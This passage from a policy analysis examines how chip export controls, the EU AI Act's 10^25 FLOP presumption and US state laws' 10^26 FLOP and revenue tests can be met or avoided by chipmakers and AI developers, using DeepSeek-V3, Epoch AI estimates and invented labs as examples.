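The 2026 rule also makes it harder to design a chip for the threshold. It applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. A seller's exports of a chip to China, measured by total processing performance, may not exceed half of its US sales of the same chip. If Nvidia made a chip only for China, like the H20, it would have no US sales, so Nvidia couldn't export any to China under the rule. The cap also limits how much computing power China can buy, which a per-chip threshold can't do.

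BIS also changed how it checks performance. The earlier rules used the highest figures that the maker claimed in its manual or brochure. Makers had a reason not to understate a chip's speed, since doing so would also put off customers. Under the 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before the shipment leaves the country, and the exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.

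Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau release (2026) that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Despite the new rule, Nvidia's August 2026 forecast for the next quarter still assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

### How DeepSeek trained around the H800's slower links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and use only eight of them for each token. The experts are spread across 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimated that this exchange would take about as long as the calculations.

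DeepSeek dealt with the problem in several ways. It wrote a schedule called DualPipe that lets a chip process one batch of data while it sends or receives another. It sent each token to experts on at most four servers. It also avoided tensor parallelism, a common method that splits a single calculation across several chips, which must then repeatedly combine their results.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper by the company's engineers, connects some of these choices to the export rule. It says that Nvidia reduced the H800's link speed to comply with regulations, and that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient on such slow links. DeepSeek also gave each server eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost speed.

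Other design choices in V3 would have made sense on unrestricted chips too. The limit of four servers mainly reduces traffic between servers, where connections are slower than those inside each server, even on the H800. H100 clusters have the same bottleneck, and a mixture-of-experts model saves computation on any chip. The export rule therefore does not account for all of V3's efficiency.

DeepSeek's account is good evidence that a skilled developer could train a leading model on chips with slower links. The company has published its code for DualPipe and for communication between chips, so outsiders can test these methods. But the account doesn't rule out a loss from the slower links. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, and its engineers spent time on problems that faster links would have eased. Nobody has published the same training run on H100s,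 so the size of the loss is unknown.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, more than a year after the 2023 rule restricted sales of the H800. The rule's new threshold applied only to later exports, so it did not affect chips that Chinese companies already owned.

### Whether the redesigns defeated the rule's purpose

One view is that Nvidia's redesigns were creative compliance, because they gave China much of what the rules were meant to withhold. The other is that the rules encouraged Nvidia to make weaker chips below the limits, so the redesigns were the restriction's intended result. BIS could have required a licence for every AI chip but chose numerical limits instead. In 2022 it described its approach as calibrated and said it had tried not to interfere unduly with trade.

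The first view is more convincing for the A800 and H800. The 2022 rule was meant to limit China's ability to develop AI for military use and surveillance, but the H800 kept all the processing speed that matters most for training. Within a year, BIS decided that chips outside the rule were nearly as good for training as those it covered. Nvidia broke no law, but the restriction achieved much less than BIS had wanted. The drafting was partly at fault, because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by failing whichever condition meant losing less performance.

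The second view fits the H20 better. The 2023 rule focused on training, and the H20 has less than half the A100's processing speed. Training a large model on H20s would have needed many more chips, with extra power and networking. The H20 was good at running models, an ability the 2023 thresholds did not measure. Whether the H20 defeated the rule's purpose depends on how broadly one reads that purpose, because BIS also worried about China using AI models in military decisions, which requires running them.

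## The EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models, whereas the American chip rules control the hardware that developers can buy. The Act uses training compute to decide which models need the closest supervision. A developer could keep a model's training compute below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit the export thresholds. There is much less evidence on whether any developer has done so, because most developers don't publish how much compute they used.

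### From the presumption to the fines

The Act places duties on providers, which are companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

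Further duties apply to models "with systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The second trigger can come months before the first, because developers plan large runs in advance. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre, propose that developers give notice when they commit resources to pre-training. They also want a clearer statement of how certain a developer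 must be that it will cross the threshold, since a company could otherwise delay its notice by keeping its plans vague.

Halden can include a rebuttal with its notice, perhaps arguing that its model is well behind the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs Halden. If not, Halden has had those duties since it crossed the threshold. A developer that does nothing while it waits for an answer is therefore taking a risk, which a smaller training run would avoid.

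The Commission can still designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

The Commission's power to designate models works somewhat like the anti-avoidance rules in tax law, except that the Commission only has to assess the model, not prove why the developer chose a smaller run. But it first has to find capable models whose providers had no duty to notify it. An internal Commission note from early 2026 also put the systemic-risk criteria among the Commission's lower priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*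 (2026). Developers may therefore consider designation unlikely for now.

Under Article 55, the provider must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. Open-source developers have more to lose by crossing the threshold, because they lose exemptions once the model has systemic risk. Below the threshold, a provider that releases its model under a free licence, with public parameters and no charge for use, does not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not need a representative there.

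Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million and is proportionally much higher for small ones. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, it is 30% of turnover. The infringement must be intentional or negligent. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, which would include a false figure for training compute.

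These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Amendments to the Act in July 2026 postponed other duties but left those on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

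### What counts as training compute

Under a recital to the Act, cumulative compute includes computation for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model). The Commission explains how it applies the Act in its guidelines of July 2025 (European Commission (2025)). The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

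An annex to the guidelines lets providers estimate compute from their use of chips or from the model's architecture, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. In simplified form, the two methods are

compute ≈ number of chips × seconds × rated speed × utilisation

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips actually reach. The second formula uses 6 because, in training, processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

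DeepSeek-V3 shows how the methods compare, because its developer published the figures for both. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The second formula gives

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s. At the chip's rated speed for 16-bit numbers, that would be about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the two methods agree if utilisation was about 35%. An outsider who assumed 50% would estimate 4.7 × 10^24. Both estimates are below the EU's threshold, but a difference that large could change whether a model closer to the threshold exceeds it.

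The guidelines treat further training differently depending on who does it. When the original provider keeps training a model, the result is still the same model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. A provider therefore can't restart the compute count by renaming an updated model. The rule may also encourage providers to improve models released before August 2025 instead of training new ones, because they might then keep their extra time to comply. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates already make it hard to distinguish new models from modified ones.

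A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 FLOP instead, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. A company that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the extra duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

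The one-third rule spares the many small companies that adapt existing models, but it could leave a gap near the threshold. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another, unconnected company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is 31% of the original. As the Commission's FAQ is worded, the second company is not a provider, and the first never crossed the threshold. The Commission might have to designate the model to bring it under the extra duties.

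### Narrow and broad counts

Developers do a lot of computing outside the final training run, and regulators have to decide how much of it to count. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper on compute accounting, they knew of only one other public set of guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that represents large AI companies. They say the Forum recommends counting only end-to-end training, letting the calculation vary with the context, and leaving out recomputation (repeating a calculation because the chip did not keep the result in memory) and discarded branches (versions of the model that the developer started to train and then dropped).

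Casper and colleagues argue that these exclusions would let developers leave out large parts of their work. The first of their seven principles is to count everything the developer spends on the project, including discarded branches and the training of any teacher model used for distillation. They exempt free, open models and data, unless the developer itself released them shortly before, for example within the previous six months. They also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing illegal images from the training data, because counting such work would discourage it.

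Under the remaining principles, developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to give auditors an itemised report explaining their reasoning. Regulators would set separate thresholds for compute and cost, so that a developer could not escape both by replacing one with the other. They would also update the rules every few months.

An invented training project at Halden shows how much the choice matters. In the table, "end-to-end training" means pre-training and fine-tuning of the final model.

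| Activity | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Frontier Model Forum | AI Act recital | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.5 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | 2.0 | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Recomputation | 1.5 | Left out | Not specified | Counted |
| Discarded branches | 2.0 | Left out | Not specified | Counted |
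| Training a teacher model | 6.0 | Left out | Not specified | Counted |
| **Total** | **20.0** | **8.5** | **At least 10.5** | **20.0** |

The same Halden model is below the EU's threshold under the Forum's rules, just above it if the count covers the recital's three named activities, and at twice the threshold on the broadest count.

A broad count is harder to manipulate because moving work from one activity to another does not change the total. But some of the compute it includes is a poor indicator of the model's capability. Recomputation does not make a model more capable, and a developer could reduce it by using chips with more memory. A developer may learn something from a discarded branch that adds nothing to the model itself. A teacher model matters much more because the student learns directly from its answers, so if compute is meant to indicate capability, the case for counting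 teachers is stronger than the case for counting recomputation.

Erben and colleagues suggest a rule between the two that would count all computation that directly contributes to changing the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They offer guidelines for attributing compute when developers use known techniques such as distillation, but acknowledge that the Act's term "cumulative compute" creates measurement problems and would benefit from further clarification.

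Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3's reported cost of under $6 million as their example of a misleadingly narrow count. In its technical report, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It also stated that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek was open about the narrow scope, even if many readers took the figure for the cost of the whole project.

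DeepSeek distilled its stronger model R1 into V3 during post-training, which used only about 5,000 of V3's chip-hours. The distillation may still have mattered, since a small amount of training on good examples can improve a model considerably. DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's base model, so a rule that added a teacher model's compute to its student's would have to avoid counting V3's pre-training twice.

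V3 would reach the EU's threshold only if the count included the work left out of DeepSeek's figure and that work totaled about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the compute of the pre-training run. DeepSeek has not published enough about its earlier experiments for outsiders to check whether the omitted work was that large.

### Four gaps in the threshold

Developers can also make a model more capable without increasing the compute that a threshold counts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to do this. The paper was written before the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, when President Biden's executive order was still in force.

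Fine-tuning was a gap mainly in the American order, which did not make clear whether it counted. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They get this figure from a scaling law in which loss falls roughly with compute to the power of 0.15. Random variation in the loss is about 1%, so they look for a 2% improvement, which requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

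or about 14.4% more compute. The EU's recital appears to count fine-tuning from the first operation, which closes this gap for a model's original provider. It may also count training that only makes a model safer, which is one reason why Pistillo and Villalobos prefer a minimum. Their minimum has a weakness that they mention in a footnote, because some methods greatly improve performance with 1% of the original compute or less.

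The gap for model reuse, which includes distillation, is harder to close. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut training compute by a factor of up to ten. A company could train a large teacher model, never sell it, and release only a smaller student model. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lowering the EU's threshold to 10^24 FLOP for models trained this way.

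Their tenfold figure is best read as an upper limit because it comes partly from students that were much smaller than their teachers, and a smaller student isn't always as capable. In one comparison they plot, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Regulating students of large teachers seems the better proposal because it doesn't depend on an exact multiplier, although the regulator would have to know that the teacher exists. The Commission may already have some power over hidden teachers. Its FAQ treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it sells, and training the student could arguably be such a process.

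Model expansion means adding new parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, this took 20 to 76% less compute than training from scratch. The EU's cumulative count should include both stages of training, so splitting the work between them does not lower the total. But because expansion saves compute, a developer can still match the abilities of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP while keeping its own total below that threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 if regulators want to allow for the largest savings.

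The fourth gap is inference, since none of the thresholds counts the computation that a model uses to answer requests. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would add the equivalent amount to the training total. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might normally use about 10^11 operations per request. If its developer raised this to 10^14, regulators would treat the model as if its training had taken 10^26 FLOP. (Their own example raises it to 10^15, which they describe as a thousandfold increase, although it is ten thousandfold.)

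This last proposal is the least practical. The amount of inference can change with each request, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The provider also can't know before training how much inference its customers will use. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that a developer might find the method too expensive to use as a way around the rules.

Their proposals for reuse, expansion and inference rely on multipliers from experiments that were not designed to measure them. If a regulator wrote such multipliers into law, developers would dispute them and look for methods that the law does not list. The Commission's power to designate models covers all four gaps without any multiplier, but it gives developers less certainty and the Commission more work.

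### Looking for adaptation in the data

Many developers had a reason to look for such gaps once the EU agreed on the Act in December 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, has the best public data on model sizes. It lists 33 models with estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that are probably below the threshold but can't be ruled out. The list seems to stop in mid-2025, about when the Act's duties began.

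Five of the 33 models have estimates of 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP: Aramco Metabrain AI, Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large and Pangu Ultra. This cluster is not evidence of avoidance, since a developer avoiding the threshold would stop below it, but it isn't good evidence against avoidance either. Epoch first calculated 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Inflection-2.5, based on its developer's statement that the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch then raised the estimate to 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, whose developer had reported using that amount. Without this adjustment, Inflection-2.5 would not be on the list.

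Epoch rates its compute estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models, and it gives no number for eight. When developers disclose too little, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the model's score. When Epoch tested this method by hiding the true figures for some models, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

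| Model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama-3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Errors of this size could easily hide bunching. With an average error, the estimate for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could fall between about 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. In the invented example of a notch, no developer reduced its compute by more than a factor of 1.78, which is less than Epoch's average error. Even if every developer near the real threshold responded the same way, the estimates would probably still place their models on both sides of it.

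The method also has trouble detecting this kind of response because Epoch infers high training compute from a good score. If a developer stayed below the threshold by using better data or distillation, its model would score well for its compute, and Epoch would tend to overestimate that compute. Llama-3 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B are both below the threshold, but the method puts them above it. Their developers may have had no interest in the EU's rule, but the data would look the same if they had deliberately avoided it.

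Direct evidence that a developer stayed below the threshold because of the AI Act would have to come from the developer's plans or public statements, which Epoch did not set out to collect. A model's size is not enough to show this. Apertus, a public Swiss model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the second formula. That is below the threshold, but a limited budget or limited supercomputer time could explain it as well as the AI Act could.

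The Commission can find out much more than Epoch. Providers of general-purpose models must record their computing resources and energy use and hand over these records on request, except for some open-source models below the threshold. The Commission could therefore look for bunching with exact figures, but it would still have few models to study and would rely on figures from companies with an interest in the result. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the chip-based and architecture-based estimates for each model, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Comparing the estimates would reveal careless errors, but a dishonest provider could make the two agree. Monitoring clusters would help to find undeclared training runs.

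### Enforcement so far

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives an address for notifications but does not name any model that a provider has notified or the Commission has designated. Without names, outsiders can't compare the models the Commission supervises with Epoch's list or check whether any provider has failed to notify.

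The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

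The requests show that the Commission is willing to use its powers, but in this account they concern how providers carry out their duties, and none covers how providers calculated their compute. The 30 companies had missed a duty that applies to all general-purpose models, above or below 10^25 FLOP, so their failure isn't evidence that they were responding to that threshold.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. That month, several European organisations also wrote an open letter to EU leaders, backed by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The organisations pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The French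 labour inspectors had records that would have exposed under-reporting and did not use them. The Commission has the legal power to demand records, but it would also need staff who can check them.

### The effort to change the number

In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing the Commission to raise the EU's compute threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification.

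The two governments' motive was openly economic, and raising the threshold would free some companies from duties without making their models any safer. But a higher threshold can also be justified because developers now pass 10^25 FLOP with models that are no longer among the most advanced. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would require raising the threshold as training runs grow. Since independent experts also support a revision, it is hard to dismiss as a favour to industry, but agreeing that the threshold is outdated does not determine how much higher it should be.

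Epoch lists two models from the French company Mistral, with estimates of 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so raising the threshold to 3 × 10^25 would exclude both. It would leave 11 of the 25 models that have numerical estimates. A threshold of 10^26, the figure used in the American state laws, would leave only two, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3. The estimates are uncertain and omit everything released after mid-2025, but they show that a modest change could exempt particular companies while keeping many of the largest models covered.

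The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from wider reforms of EU digital law. The internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April, the Commission had still not committed to a change.

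The July 2026 amendments left the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, as the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51 shows. The Commission's web page describes the threshold as "currently under review". Uuk's account of the November meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, mentions a discussion of technological developments but no new threshold.

The long review may affect what developers do. A company planning a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP can reasonably expect the threshold to rise during the model's commercial life, so an expensive redesign to stay below the current threshold looks less worthwhile. The company might instead delay the model's European release or spend the money lobbying for the higher threshold.

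## The 10^26 FLOP threshold and tests of company size in US law

American lawmakers use a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The states that have adopted it, California, New York and Illinois, also consider the developer's size. A developer can therefore avoid the strictest duties by training a smaller model or by being a smaller company. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the rules apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving its offices elsewhere.

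### How the number passed from one law to the next

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety protocols and outside audits. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Illinois's law also uses the figure, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

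SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of its successor bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators added the cost test by amendment because critics expected cheaper computing to bring ordinary models over the compute threshold, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Ball and Ramakrishnan also write that no research had found models above 10^26 to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the bill chose the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

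Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same pair of tests. That version applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for covered models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). After negotiations with the governor, New York instead adopted California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

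| Measure | Status | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | None |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Passed in June 2025, later replaced | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models |
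| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Further duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Further duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Further duties above $500 million in revenue |

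### What the three state laws count

In AGORA's copy of the text, SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The EU counts only floating-point operations. Including integer operations prevents developers from avoiding California's count by training with integer arithmetic.

The compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. The New York State Senate text and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the engrossed version of SB 315, which preceded the signed Act) use the same words. All three texts also add the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it.

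These definitions do not mention synthetic data or distillation. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other uncertain cases. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, and regulators would have to decide whether to count the repeated work. If models begin to learn continuously after release, computing used to serve customers might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, so a model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another even though the statutes use the same words.

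None of these texts raises the threshold automatically. California's yearly review of the definitions, first due by 1 January 2027, produces only recommendations, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will recommend updates in a yearly report starting in 2028. The Illinois bill would impose a similar duty starting in 2029.

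Accounts conflict on how SB 1047 would have handled updating. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) wrote in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that the bill's final draft allowed no updating except for inflation. The Assembly committee, which is the better authority on a bill from its own legislature, describes a board that would have adopted regulations on which models the bill covered.

### Why lawmakers added a revenue test

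A compute threshold alone treats a start-up with one large model like a trillion-dollar company. SB 53's findings state that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law therefore has two tiers. Every developer above 10^26 FLOP must publish a short transparency report, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, while the more expensive duties apply only to developers with higher revenue.

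The legislature acknowledged that a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. In another finding, it warned that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be needed.

An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended.

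This is good evidence that political pressure changed a threshold before it took effect, but weaker evidence that AI developers changed it for their own benefit. The higher threshold helps only companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, and the committee's analysis does not name a developer in that range that asked for it. The largest developers had more to gain from the removal of the audits.

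### Responses to tests of compute, cost and revenue

As computing gets cheaper, a compute test covers more developers, while a cost test exempts larger training runs. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations, SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have excluded models trained with less than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price halved, that minimum would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26. This keeps small developers outside the law as prices fall, but it also exempts increasingly capable models each year.

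Developers could also influence the price. A hypothetical run of 60 million chip-hours costs $120 million at $2 an hour and $96 million at $1.60. A developer might get the lower price from a cloud company that has invested in it, and a developer that owns its chips has to estimate a price. A law can limit this influence by counting every chip-hour at a market rate.

Revenue is harder to misstate, because auditors and tax authorities already check it. A company near the threshold could stay below it by selling a business or delaying some sales until January, but a developer would rarely give up $50 million in sales to avoid publishing a safety framework. The bigger weakness of a revenue test is that it doesn't count money from investors. A lab could raise $3 billion, train one of the world's most capable models, sell almost nothing and remain in the lower tier.

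| Test | Likely response near the line | Independent record | Effect of cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Train with less compute or use a narrower count | Cloud bills, if the developer rents its chips | Covers more models |
| Training cost | Negotiate or assume a lower price | Invoices or market prices | Covers fewer models of a given size |
| Revenue | Sell a business, sell through a partner or delay sales | Audited accounts and tax returns | No direct effect |

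SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model, which would have created another record of compute. The committee's summary of SB 53 includes no such duty, so California is less likely to catch a developer that under-reports its compute.

Modest penalties further reduce the incentive to adapt. In New York, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. The penalty sections of the New York law and the Illinois bill apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that crosses 10^26 FLOP takes on reporting duties but faces no fine under those sections for missing them. Companies therefore have more incentive to stay below the revenue line than below the compute threshold, though neither incentive is very strong.

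### A lab with $450 million in revenue

Lindmere, an invented lab, had $450 million in revenue last year and has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer in all three states but not a large one. Its transparency report only has to give basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses of the model. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

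Suppose a cloud company with $60 billion in revenue sells access to Lindmere's model. Customers pay the cloud company $150 million, and it pays Lindmere $30 million. Lindmere's revenue rises to $480 million, but it would have risen to $600 million if Lindmere had sold directly to the same customers. The cloud company does not become a frontier developer, because the New York law's definition excludes companies that only license, host or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

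| Arrangement | Revenue that counts | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Lindmere alone | $450 million | No |
| Cloud company sells the model and pays Lindmere $30 million | $480 million | No |
| Cloud company buys a minority stake without gaining control | $450 million | No |
| Lindmere buys a software firm with $80 million in revenue | $530 million | Yes |
| Cloud company buys Lindmere | About $60 billion | Yes |

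The minority stake could cause a dispute, because the definitions of an affiliate depend on control but set no ownership threshold for it. A cloud company with 30% of the shares, a board seat and an exclusive contract to supply chips might have considerable influence over Lindmere. Selling through the cloud company would keep Lindmere in the lower tier only briefly, because 5% revenue growth would then take it past $500 million.

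A partnership could also divide the training. This would not change Lindmere's status, because its existing model already makes it a frontier developer. But suppose two labs that have never trained a frontier model each carry out half of a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The result is a frontier model, but California defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use. On a literal reading, neither lab is a frontier developer, because each has used exactly 10^26 operations and the threshold requires more than that.

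New York avoids this result by defining "person" to include a joint venture or any "group of persons acting in concert". The Illinois bill does the same. SB 53's own definitions contain no equivalent, although a California court might still treat the two partners as one developer. Even New York's wording might not cover two unconnected companies, such as one that releases an open model and another that later continues training it.

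### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main target of regulation. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It would therefore cover a well-funded lab that has no sales, which a revenue test would miss.

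Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute has become a worse guide to capability since OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. They think the smaller o3-mini, which matched o1 in mathematics and coding, was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They also cite estimates that training after the main run had grown from about 1% of total training compute to between 10 and 20%, which makes disputes over how to count operations more important.

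Some risks also come from the company as a whole. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from theft, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. A law that applies to companies can require them to report regularly on such activities without defining when an updated model becomes a new one.

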